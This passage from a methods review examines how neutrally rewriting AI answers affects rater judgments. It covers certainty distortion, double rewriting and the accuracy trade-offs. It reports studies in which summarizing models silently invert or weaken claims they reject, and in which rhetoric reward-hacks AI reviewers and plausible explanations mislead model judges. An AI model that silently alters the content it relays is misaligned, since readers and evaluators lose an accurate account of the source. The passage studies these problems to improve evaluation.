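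Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced distortion, but not enough. The average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. With the instruction about certainty, increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common. This helps a ranking based on thousands of answers, where opposite errors partly cancel out, more than it helps a rater judging a single pair.

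The rates may be lower for most AI answers, which are longer than one sentence. When the models rewrote whole academic abstracts, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that the researchers could match, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. These figures are provisional because the researchers have not validated this version of the judge against human judgments.

Even correcting grammar can change an argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, which no longer followed.

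The researchers used numerical representations of meaning to compare model edits of 86 such essays with the students' own revisions. The models' edits were further in meaning from the originals than the students' revisions were, even when the models were told to make minimal changes. But the models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have encouraged larger changes than a plain request for neutral prose would.

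### Wrong answers that become right

When researchers want to know whether raters can recognize the right answer, the most serious risk is that the rewriter silently corrects errors. If it changes "boiling removes lead" to "boiling does not remove lead", raters no longer have a chance to notice the mistake.

The most detailed evidence comes from summarization. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) created 940 pairs of documents written in the style of institutional reports. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which models accept in one and reject in the other. They asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarize the documents, and a model judge decided whether each summary reported the claim as written.

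Every model reported the claims it accepted more faithfully than those it rejected, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which faithfully reported about 99% of the claims it accepted and 66.7% of those it rejected.

Many of these failures would be easy to notice. On sensitive material, such as health misinformation and social stereotypes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the requests about claims it rejected. It reversed the claim without notice, which the researchers call silent inversion, in only 1.3% of cases. Silent inversion was much more common in some other models.

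Silent inversion became more frequent after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Before this stage, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, an open model, silently inverted 6.2% of the sensitive claims it rejected, compared with 46.9% afterwards. The overall gap in faithfulness tended to grow with model size, from 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 26.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version. A more capable rewriter may therefore be more likely to correct what it reads.

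The gap was smaller for less sensitive errors. When models answered a question from the document instead of summarizing it, the average gap across 19 open models was 30.6 points for sensitive claims, 9.5 for factual and mathematical ones, and 0.5 for contested questions on which the models had no firm belief. The claim about boiling lead out of water is a factual error, but a model might also treat it as dangerous health advice.

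The tone of the original may matter too. The researchers tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation, which were less formal than the invented reports. When asked directly for a summary, the models misreported 37.2% to 45.7% of the posts, mostly by weakening the claims. Across all the tests on these posts, silent inversion occurred only twice in 4,592 responses.

Weakening a false claim can make raters seem more accurate than they are. If the rewriter changes "boiling removes lead" to "boiling is said to remove lead" but leaves the correct answer alone, raters may choose the correct answer because of that hint. A disclaimer would be an even stronger hint, although Zahraei and colleagues reasonably count a summary with a separate disclaimer as faithful. An unfaithful rewriter can therefore hide an error from raters or point it out to them.

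Another study found almost no effect of disbelief. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open models turn lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some lists were true, and in others the researchers had swapped in wrong names, dates or places. On a faithfulness scale from 1 to 5, sentences based on false lists scored only 0.05 lower than those based on true lists. With a second model judge, which agreed less well with human annotators, the difference was 0.18, so a poor choice of judge can make the effect look three to four times as large.

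One possible explanation is that the facts were obscure. Even the best model correctly classified only 54% of the lists as true, false or fictional, so the models often had little knowledge that could conflict with a list. But among the largest models, lists they classified as false scored only 0.02 lower than those they classified as true. Turning a short list into a sentence also gives a model less freedom than summarizing a report. The models still corrected some facts. When a list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the real year, 1620.

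Models may rarely correct errors when they copy typed text. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) asked models to transcribe images of false handwritten equations, such as 37 × 9 = 533. Ten open models corrected the equation in 0.9% to 8% of readings, and nine of them did so more often than their ordinary misreadings could explain. When the models copied the same equations from typed text, the rate was at most 0.7%. A neutral rewriter does more than copy, but researchers could tell it to copy numbers and formulas exactly.

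Telling a model not to correct errors reduces its corrections but doesn't eliminate them. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), two models given such an instruction introduced roughly 30% to 50% fewer errors when transcribing scrambled or altered words. Zahraei and colleagues' instruction to be faithful raised the overall faithfulness score by a median of 8.8 points across 15 models, but five of them became less faithful. Researchers therefore need to test the instruction on the rewriter they plan to use.

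Silent correction and certainty distortion may have different causes. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's belief in a claim and how it changed the claim's stated certainty. If the causes do differ, choosing questions on which the rewriter has no strong belief could reduce silent correction but would not stop the rewriter from changing hedges.

### How repairs affect the results

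Suppose that raters who see the original answers choose the correct one 62% of the time. A rewriter then repairs 30% of the wrong answers. In those pairs both answers are now correct, so raters can only guess which one was correct originally. If rewriting changes nothing else, their accuracy is

$$0.7 \times 62\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 58.4\%$$

The raters judge as well as before, but 30% of the pairs no longer test their judgment. The next table shows the result for three repair rates and, in the last column, the accuracy raters would need on the unrepaired pairs to keep the overall figure at 62%.

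| Wrong answers repaired | Overall accuracy | Accuracy needed on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.4% | 62.6% |
| 10% | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 58.4% | 67.1% |

A repair rate of 5% lowers raters' measured accuracy by less than a percentage point, a drop few studies could detect. At 30%, rewriting would have to improve raters' accuracy on the remaining pairs by about 5 points to appear to have no effect overall.

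Repairing wrong answers also distorts rankings, because the model that makes more mistakes benefits more. If model A is wrong on 10% of questions and model B on 30%, repairing 30% of each model's wrong answers lowers these rates to 7% and 21%. A's advantage shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14, and B gets credit for the rewriter's corrections.

### Cutting and padding to a target length

A rewriter usually can't shorten an answer much by cutting repetition alone, because there is little of it. *Beyond Truncation* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2% to 6% of the sentences in ordinary answers from open models restated something the reader had already seen. Telling three models to be concise shortened their answers by 36% to 50%, but the models did this by writing different answers that covered less. Some of the missing material may have been useless, but a rewriter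 that halves an answer still has to choose which content to remove before the rater sees it.

The researchers also built a system that tried to remove only repetition. It hid a sentence if a second model judged that it was already implied by the text shown so far. The researchers read 936 of these omissions and found that 59% harmed the answer. In a list of names, for example, the system could keep "It is a unisex name" after one name and hide the same sentence after the others. It also hid sentences that gave the actual answer, such as "The chemical symbol for sodium is Na", because they resembled the question. With a more cautious version, about one omission in ten still harmed the answer.

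Small cuts can make a correct answer wrong. In the tap-water example, shortening "a filter certified for lead" to "a filter" makes the advice unreliable, because many filters don't remove lead. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) describes a similar failure with mathematics problems. When a model compressed a problem too much, the shortened version could omit a quantity or condition, and a solver that had been right would then get the problem wrong. Rewriting without shortening caused less of this harm.

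Lengthening a text risks adding claims the original didn't make, because the rewriter needs something to add. In one example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a student had written that self-driving cars already existed and that Google was testing them. Asked to expand the essay, Gemini 2.5 Flash added that their widespread use "presents a complex dual potential", an assessment that wasn't in the student's passage.

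Readers may reward material that the AI adds. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, readers rated AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative than the writers' own. Part of that gain probably came from points the AI added, because in about two thirds of cases it had only a rating or bullet points to expand. A short answer that is padded in rewriting could therefore win votes for content its writer didn't provide.

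### Checking the rewrites

The most thorough check is to split the original answer into separate claims and look for each one in the rewrite. Answer A contains four claims: boiling doesn't remove lead, it probably raises the concentration slightly, this happens because some water evaporates, and the remedy is a filter certified for lead. Checking the rewrite's claims against the original in the same way then shows any additions.

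If the questions have known answers, researchers can also check whether rewriting changed the correctness of the final answer. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in a project on teaching mathematics. The researchers put correct and deliberately flawed solutions into the same step-by-step format, aiming to preserve the reasoning even where it was wrong. They compared the final answers with the known ones and added a separate verification step.

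A second model can check many rewrites cheaply, but it may have the same urge to correct. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, told model judges to grade answers against a reference, then replaced some references with false ones. If a judge accepts a true answer that contradicts a false reference, it makes the same mistake as a checker that overlooks a silent correction. If it rejects an answer that matches the false reference, it makes the same mistake as a checker that rejects a faithful rewrite. These are the error rates across four sets of questions when the false references were plausible:

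| Model judge | Missed corrections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.7–3.6% | Under 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.5–6.3% | 20.1–39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.7–59.2% | 0.2–2.7% |

GPT-5's results suggest that a strong model can catch most silent corrections. But each answer in the test was a single sentence about one fact, and a checker may miss more corrections in a long answer with many claims.

As a checker, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 20% to 40% of faithful copies of false answers, but only about 1% to 5% of faithful copies of true ones. If researchers discarded every rewrite it rejected, they would lose mostly wrong answers, especially those whose errors it detected, and the remaining pairs would not be a fair sample.

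Automatic checks can also miss changes in certainty. Entailment models, which judge whether one text follows from another, are often used to check faithfulness. Alyosify and colleagues tested safeguards built around such a model. The safeguards caught nearly all changes to numbers and names but missed 49% of changes to modal words such as "may". Asking a model which text sounds more certain, as Belem and colleagues did, is a better way to detect changes in certainty.

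Human audits are necessary because automatic checks can miss serious damage. When Alyosify and colleagues asked another model about the omissions they had found harmful, it rated the missing content as recoverable by readers in about nine out of ten cases. Human judgment is also imperfect. Belem and colleagues' annotators agreed only weakly with one another, so at least two auditors should independently judge changes in certainty.

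The size of an audit limits which error rates it can rule out. If auditors find no errors in 100 randomly chosen rewrites, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Silent correction can happen only to wrong answers. If 20 of those 100 answers were originally wrong and auditors find no silent corrections, the rewriter could still be correcting up to 14% of wrong answers. Auditors should therefore sample right and wrong answers separately.

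When a rewrite fails, the rewriter should start again from the original, because paraphrasing a paraphrase can distort the content further. If several attempts fail, researchers should drop the pair and report how many pairs they dropped for each model. They should also report how many of the failed rewrites came from right answers and how many from wrong ones, since one kind may fail more often than the other.

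Another option is to generate several rewrites and keep the most faithful. Röttger and colleagues tried this with political opinions, using a reward model to choose the version that distorted the writer's stance least. This reduced distortion, whereas a 113-word instruction to preserve the stance made no significant difference. The writers were less willing to accept the chosen rewrites, but that matters less in neutral rewriting, where the text only has to be faithful to the original.

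## Separating the effect of style from the effect of being rewritten

Raters who see neutral versions may vote differently for reasons other than the missing style. Suppose more people choose answer A, the terse one about lead in tap water, after the answers are rewritten. This may be because B's bold type no longer sways them. But the rewriter may also have made A's explanation clearer than the original, and we can't distinguish these causes by the votes alone.

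Language models often make changes that nobody requested. In *Beemo* (2024), two models changed more of the machine-written text they edited than their prompts specified. If researchers compare originals with rewrites, they count the effects of these changes as effects of style. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) propose in *RATE* that researchers rewrite each text twice and compare the two rewrites. They developed this method, called double rewriting, to study reward models, but the reasoning also applies to human raters.

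### How double rewriting works

Suppose researchers want to know how much a reward model favours a cheerful tone. The naive method is to subtract the average score of gloomy texts from the average score of cheerful ones. If the gloomy texts also contain more typos, the result includes the penalty for typos.

Comparing each text with a single rewrite of it keeps the topic the same. Researchers tell a language model to make gloomy texts cheerful and cheerful texts gloomy without changing anything else, then compare the scores before and after. But if the model also fixes typos, that could account for some of the difference in scores.

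In double rewriting, the model rewrites the text a second time to restore its original tone. For example, a gloomy text becomes cheerful and then gloomy again. The researchers compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original's score. Since neither rewrite has typos, the difference between their scores reflects the tone.

In symbols, let *y* be the original, *y*′ the first rewrite, *y*″ the rewrite of that rewrite, and *R* the score. The estimated effect of the feature for one text is

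$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(y'') - R(y') & \text{if the original has the feature} \\ R(y') - R(y'') & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Averaging δ over all texts gives the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, or RATE.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, and GPT-4o rewrote each review to start with the other kind of letter and then back again. These are a reward model's scores for two reviews, the first with typos in 30% of its words:

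| Original | Score of original | Score of first rewrite | Score of second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The naive method subtracts −5.2 from −7.6, which gives an estimated effect of −2.4 points for starting with a vowel. The single rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. The double rewrite gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05, which is close to the true effect of zero.

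The method is guaranteed to work on average under two assumptions. To state them, Reber and colleagues split the score into two parts:

$$R = g(W, Z) + h(\xi)$$

Here *W* is the feature being studied (1 if present, 0 if absent), *Z* is everything the rewriter leaves alone, and ξ is everything it might change by accident, such as typos. One assumption is that these accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so a model that makes a text gloomy is as likely to fix its typos as one that makes it cheerful. The other is that the accidental changes add to the score without interacting with the rest. A fixed typo must be worth the same in a gloomy text as in a cheerful one. The side effects then cancel:

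$$E[\delta] = \big(g(1,Z) + E[h(\xi)]\big) - \big(g(0,Z) + E[h(\xi)]\big) = g(1,Z) - g(0,Z)$$

The rewriter doesn't have to make identical changes each time, as long as they have the same effect on average.

### Tests on reward models

As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

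They then tested a classifier that rates how positive a text is and whose ratings should not depend on length. Using about 9,000 film reviews, they raised the share of long texts among the positive reviews from 50% to 100% and lowered it among the negative ones from 50% to zero. The naive estimate of length's effect changed sharply. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but became more negative as the imbalance grew, while the double-rewrite estimate hardly changed. In a third test, on 5,148 answers with human ratings of helpfulness, the estimates from both rewriting methods were much steadier than the naive one, so a single rewrite is sometimes adequate.

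Much of what looks like an effect of length can come from cleaning up the answer. One answer in the study, about the history of first-person shooter games, is informal and starts without a capital letter. Its score rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o made it longer. When GPT-4o shortened it again, the score fell only to 0.147, so about four fifths of the gain had little to do with length.

Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from this collection with their scores. With single rewrites, the longer version scored higher in all eight, by an average of 0.019. With double rewrites, it scored higher in five, and the average difference was 0.002. Eight answers are too few for a precise estimate, but in the full comparison, across several leading reward models, the naive method also gave much larger effects of length than double rewriting did. The researchers suggest that the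 supposed length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive tests.

Single rewrites can still be useful when researchers need only a rough correction. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) make mostly stylistic edits and use the resulting score changes to find which model judges in a panel react to presentation. They then reduce the influence of those reactions. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, their panel was right 64.6% of the time, against 59.6% for the best alternative method. A simple program can make some of their edits, such as adding formatting marks or swapping the order of two answers, without a rewriter's side effects.

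### When the side effects don't cancel

Rewriting a text in one direction can change it more than rewriting it in the other. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 produce confident and cautious versions of 504 conference papers. The originals averaged 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, much closer to the confident versions (0.8) than to the cautious ones (13.6). The cautious versions also scored lower on an automatic measure of factual consistency, 0.895 compared with 0.965, where 1 is best. Removing hedges and emphatic words before scoring raised the cautious versions to 0.935, which suggests that the hedges account for part of the gap. AI reviewers consistently favoured the confident versions, but some of that preference could be a response to other changes.

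The direction of a rewrite can also be poorly defined. Reber and colleagues asked for a positive and then a negative version of a question about folding clothes. The question was neutral, so neither rewrite had a sensible tone to restore, and the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

The assumption that effects add up can also fail. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), model judges checked passages in which a claim had been altered, for example by changing "often" to "always". They approved the alteration 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite than when it was the only change. Polish could interact with errors in a similar way if it makes a false claim harder to notice. If the rewriter silently corrects the claim, that interaction disappears, and double rewriting underestimates the effect of polish.

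Heavier editing of wrong answers can also make a right answer less likely to win when raters compare it with a wrong one. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 in the model of a vote, which gives it a 73% chance of winning. If the rewriter's clean-up adds 0.1 to its appeal and 0.5 to the wrong answer's, the lead falls to 0.6 and the chance to 65%. Restoring the original style in a second rewrite doesn't undo this, because the clean-up affects both rewritten versions. Double rewriting would then measure the effect of style correctly, but for a pair whose wrong answer is better than the original.

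### Rewritten papers and AI reviewers

A large experiment on scientific papers shows how misleading it can be to compare a rewrite only with the original. For Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, the starting point was 120 submissions to ICLR, a major AI conference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in 12 ways, increasing or decreasing one of six rhetorical features. Five AI reviewers then scored the papers out of 10, under both a standard and a strict prompt. These are the average changes from the original score:

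| Feature | Version with more of it | Version with less of it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable results | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Confidence about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of language | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

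The last column serves a similar purpose to double rewriting, because both versions have been through the same rewriter. It matters most for the prominence of contributions. Making the contributions more prominent raised the score by 0.19 points, but making them less prominent also raised it slightly, so testing only the more prominent version would overstate the effect of prominence.

The rewriters were told to preserve the scientific content, but automatic checks covered only structural elements such as citations, labels and equations. The rewriters could reword captions and the interpretation of results, so some of the larger differences may come from changes in what the papers claimed.

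Rewriting seemed to raise the scores of papers that had originally scored low, whether it added more of a feature or reduced it. GPT-5.5, as a reviewer, gave 12 of the originals between 1 and 3 points. When GPT-5.5 also rewrote these papers, versions with more of a feature gained 0.71 points on average and versions with less gained 0.58. Papers with high original scores lost points in both cases. Among the 62 that Qwen 3.5 Flash scored at 8 or above, versions with more of a feature lost 0.43 points on average and versions with less lost 0.76.

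One explanation is that rewriting improves weak papers and damages strong ones. Another is regression to the mean, in which an unusually low or high score tends to be followed by a more typical one. If an AI reviewer usually gives a paper 5 points but happens to give the original 3, a return to 5 after rewriting looks like a 2-point gain even if the rewriter changed nothing. The limits of the scale can add to the pattern. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 104 of the 120 originals 8 points, so those scores had more room to fall than to rise.

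The human reviewers' scores offer a way to check this, because an AI reviewer's chance error doesn't affect them. Li and colleagues also had the models strengthen all six features at once, and reported the average change in the AI score with the papers grouped in two ways:

| Original score | Grouped by the AI reviewer's score | Grouped by the human score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +1.42 | +0.28 |
| 4–5 | +0.51 | +0.23 |
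| 6–7 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| 8–10 | −0.88 | +0.20 (fewer than five papers) |

The steep decline in the middle column nearly disappears when papers are grouped by human scores. Regression to the mean therefore probably explains much of the decline, as Li and colleagues acknowledge it might. The check isn't conclusive, because the AI and human scores had rank correlations of only 0.40 to 0.62. If rewriting really does help papers that an AI reviewer considers weak, grouping by human scores would make that effect look smaller too.

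Li and colleagues also reviewed some papers three times with GPT-5 mini and found that averaging the three reviews barely changed the overall effect of each feature. This supports the first of the two tables, but it doesn't show what happened to low-scored papers. A direct test would use one review of each original to form the groups and a separate review to measure the change.

Comparing a version with more of a feature to one with less of it largely removes the effect of regression to the mean, which affects both equally. For GPT-5.5's 12 low-scored papers, each version seemed to gain more than half a point, but the difference between the two was only 0.13 points.

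### What human raters would need to see

The same confusion would arise if one group of people judged original answers and another judged neutral versions. There is some evidence that people respond to rewriting itself. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, annotators preferred a correction that rewrote the sentence to one that didn't in 10 of the 12 pairs on which they agreed. But that is a small sample, and the rewrites may have been better.

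A third group would help to separate the causes. Its members would see answers that the rewriter had first made neutral and then returned to their original styles. The researchers would assign raters to groups at random, and each rater would see only one version of a pair. Here are invented results for pairs in which one original has much more formatting:

| Group | What raters see | Share choosing the answer that had more formatting |
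|---|---|---|
| Original | Both answers as written | 60% |
| Neutral | Both answers in the neutral style | 48% |
| Restyled | Both neutral versions, returned to their original styles | 55% |

With only the original and neutral groups, researchers would attribute all 12 percentage points to style. The restyled group suggests that style accounts for 7 points and the rewriter's other changes for 5. If those other changes had instead favoured the heavily formatted answer, they could have hidden the effect of style completely.

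A simpler control would be to paraphrase each original once without changing its style. This resembles the placebo edit in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026), which tested whether rewritten search results help a model because they contain the answer. The researchers removed the answer from one copy of each text and an unrelated passage of the same size from another, then subtracted the effect of the unrelated removal. But *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) notes that AI-written text tends to stay largely unchanged when rewritten, so a same-style paraphrase might leave in place flaws that neutral rewriting removes. Making the answer neutral first ensures that the control goes through the same changes.

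The restyled answers have been through the rewriter twice and the neutral ones only once, and the extra pass could affect the comparison. When Claude Opus 4.8 strengthened all six features in Li and colleagues' papers, the average gain under the standard prompt was 0.29 points after one pass and 0.41 after two. To equalize the number of passes, researchers could rewrite the neutral answers once more in the same neutral style and show that version to the neutral group.

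Restoring the original style is also harder than in Reber and colleagues' experiments, which changed one feature at a time. An answer's style includes its length, tone, layout and many small habits. The instructions for restoring it could specify 60 words, three bold phrases and a friendly greeting, but the rewriter shouldn't see the original answer, because it might copy back content that the neutral version had lost. If the instructions omitted a habit, the restyled version would lack it, and the effect of that habit would be counted as a side effect of rewriting. The 7 points in the example would then underestimate the effect of style.

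The third group also requires more votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point difference between the original and restyled groups, researchers would need about 1,500 votes in each, nearly twice as many as for the 7-point difference. The votes would measure only how much style had influenced the choices. To find out whether removing that influence leads to better choices, researchers need questions with known correct answers.

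## Do raters judge correctness more accurately after rewriting?

Rewriting can remove the influence of style without helping raters choose the correct answer. If the models that format well are also correct more often, a rater who prefers answers with bold type will often be right. Whether rewriting makes raters more accurate therefore depends partly on how often the more polished answer is wrong.

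### When removing polish lowers accuracy

Suppose that, in the additive model of a vote, one answer in each pair is correct and its content gives it a lead of 0.5. One of the two answers is also more polished, which adds 1.0 in its favor.

| Pair | Lead of the correct answer | Chance that a rater chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is more polished | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | 82% |
| Wrong answer is more polished | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 | 38% |
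| Both are neutral | 0.5 | 62% |

Let *p* be the share of pairs in which the correct answer is the more polished one. Accuracy on the original answers is then 0.8176*p* + 0.3775(1 − *p*), while perfect rewriting gives 0.6225 whatever *p* is. The two are equal when

$$p = \frac{0.6225 - 0.3775}{0.8176 - 0.3775} = \frac{0.2450}{0.4401} \approx 0.56$$

Rewriting therefore raises accuracy only if the correct answer is the more polished one in less than about 56% of pairs. If it is more polished in 30% of pairs, accuracy rises from 51% to 62%. If it is more polished in 70%, accuracy falls from 69% to 62%, even though style no longer influences raters.

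When polish is unrelated to correctness, so that *p* is 50%, the gain is 2.5 percentage points, because rewriting prevents almost as many right choices as wrong ones. The gain is smaller if style matters less to raters. It is 0.2 points with a style advantage of 0.25, which is about what LMSYS found for one standard deviation of extra length.

The break-even share also depends on how well raters can judge the answers' content. If they can't tell the two answers apart, it is 50%. If the correct answer's content gives it a lead of 2, it is 68%, because raters already choose correctly 88% of the time without help from style. Polish raises that only to 95% when it is on the correct answer, but lowers it to 73% when it is on the wrong one.

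*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that a reward model chose the correct answer in 87.6% of pairs when length and formatting favoured it, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when style favoured the wrong answer. The same calculation with these figures gives a break-even share of 62%. The share may be different for people, since most kinds of exaggerated style swayed them less than they swayed reward models in controlled tests.

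Wang and colleagues then retrained the model on the same data, weighting the examples differently so that it would rely less on style. Accuracy rose to 56.6% when style favoured the wrong answer, but fell to 73.6% when style favoured the correct one. The gap shrank from 45 points to 17, but average accuracy over all three kinds of pair barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%. The retrained model was much less sensitive to style but no better at finding the correct answer. Retraining a judge differs from rewriting the answers it reads, but this result shows why researchers have to measure accuracy separately from sensitivity to style.

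### How often polish accompanies the correct answer

Preference data alone can't show how accurately raters judge correctness, because the preferred answer isn't always correct. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs in open datasets. To measure accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers.

Wrong answers to mathematics problems are often longer than correct ones. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found this for two models on two sets of problems. On the MATH set, wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports the same tendency for nearly all the models it covers.

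Some of this difference arises because models write longer answers and make more mistakes on hard questions. Raters compare answers to the same question, so length helps them only if it predicts which of those answers is correct. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared answers this way. For models trained to reason at length, shorter answers were more likely to be correct, but for general-purpose models there was no stable relationship between length and correctness.

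These findings support rewriting if raters are drawn to length, but they have limited relevance to a typical chatbot comparison. Much of the extra length is probably step-by-step working, which is different from polish. The two answers in a chatbot comparison may also come from different models, and a stronger model may be both more accurate and a better writer. Researchers can estimate how often the correct answer is the more polished one in their own data by checking a sample of questions with known answers.

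*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in people. In its experiment, persuaders raised participants' accuracy when arguing for the correct answer and lowered it when arguing for a wrong one. Language models had a larger effect than human persuaders in both directions. Persuaders choose their arguments as well as their wording, so neutral rewriting would remove only part of their influence.

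### The closest evidence from people

No published study seems to compare how accurately people judge original and neutral versions of the same answers. Researchers have nonetheless used rewriting as a precaution for years. For a user study, *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021) turned extracts from Wikipedia into full sentences by hand, so that people would choose between answers by their content.

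The closest experiment with known answers and neutral wording is about decisions made with AI advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people each made 20 predictions about whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation that the AI had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

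The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between any of the conditions, although they had expected persuasion to lower it. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and much of the increase in reliance on explanations came from cases where the AI was wrong. About 31% of those who saw neutral explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% of those who saw the two persuasive kinds, but these differences could be due to chance.

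This result makes a large benefit from neutral wording less likely, at least for this task. But participants made about 1,600 decisions with each kind of explanation, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 2 or 3 percentage points. The setup also differed from comparing rewritten answers, because the AI wrote the explanations separately instead of rewriting one text in three styles, and participants judged one prediction at a time.

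A different experiment found that confident wording makes people less likely to report errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an image, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's moral verdict with its step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. They also varied the tone by changing a few words, such as adding "perhaps" or "definitely", while keeping the length about the same.

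Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. In the regression, confident wording multiplied the odds of reporting an error by about 0.61 compared with neutral wording (coefficient −0.49). *Human feedback is not gold standard* similarly found that annotators are less likely to spot errors in assertive answers. Participants' agreement with the verdict and trust in the AI did not change significantly.

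But participants may have become more reluctant to report errors rather than worse at noticing them. They reported errors in 39.4% of cases with a missing step, 69.0% with a contradiction, 66.3% with an invented detail, and 15.5% with sound reasoning. The three kinds of flawed reasoning average 58%, well above the 46% average for the three tones, so the figures for tone seem to include sound reasoning. If they do, confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports. However, Park and colleagues found the largest effect of tone on missing steps, which suggests that participants failed to notice at least some real errors.

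If a confident tone only makes raters reluctant to object, neutrally rewriting two equally confident answers makes raters more critical of both but doesn't help them choose. If a confident tone hides errors, rewriting could make raters more accurate even when both answers had the same tone. The additive model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that style never changes how well raters can judge the content.

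Some expressions of confidence are useful, however. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people became better at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones when the wording of its explanations matched the model's confidence. A rewriter that gives every answer the same level of certainty would remove this benefit, which is another reason to treat certainty as part of an answer's content.

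### When a plain explanation is misleading

A neutral rewrite keeps an answer's explanation, and a plain explanation can itself mislead a judge. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 model judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The answer stayed the same while the explanation changed. Some explanations were plain justifications or step-by-step reasoning, and others used one of 41 persuasion techniques. These are the average rates at which the judges rejected the answers:

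| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Plain explanations misled the judges about as much as persuasive ones. The researchers had three models rate how rhetorical each persuasive explanation was. Across the 41 techniques, the correlation between these ratings and how much a technique lowered rejections of wrong answers was zero. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered rejections by 15.2 percentage points, and dense information, the least rhetorical, lowered them by 14.4.

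Whether the text supports the particular answer seems to matter more. Vague text that could accompany any answer made the judges slightly more likely to reject answers, and reasoning taken from a different question made them much more likely to. If the same is true of people, rewriting "the heat breaks the lead down" in a flat tone would not remove the main reason it persuades them.

Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong, *d*′, from its readiness to accept answers, *c*:

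$$d' = z(W) - z(R), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(W) + z(R)\big]$$

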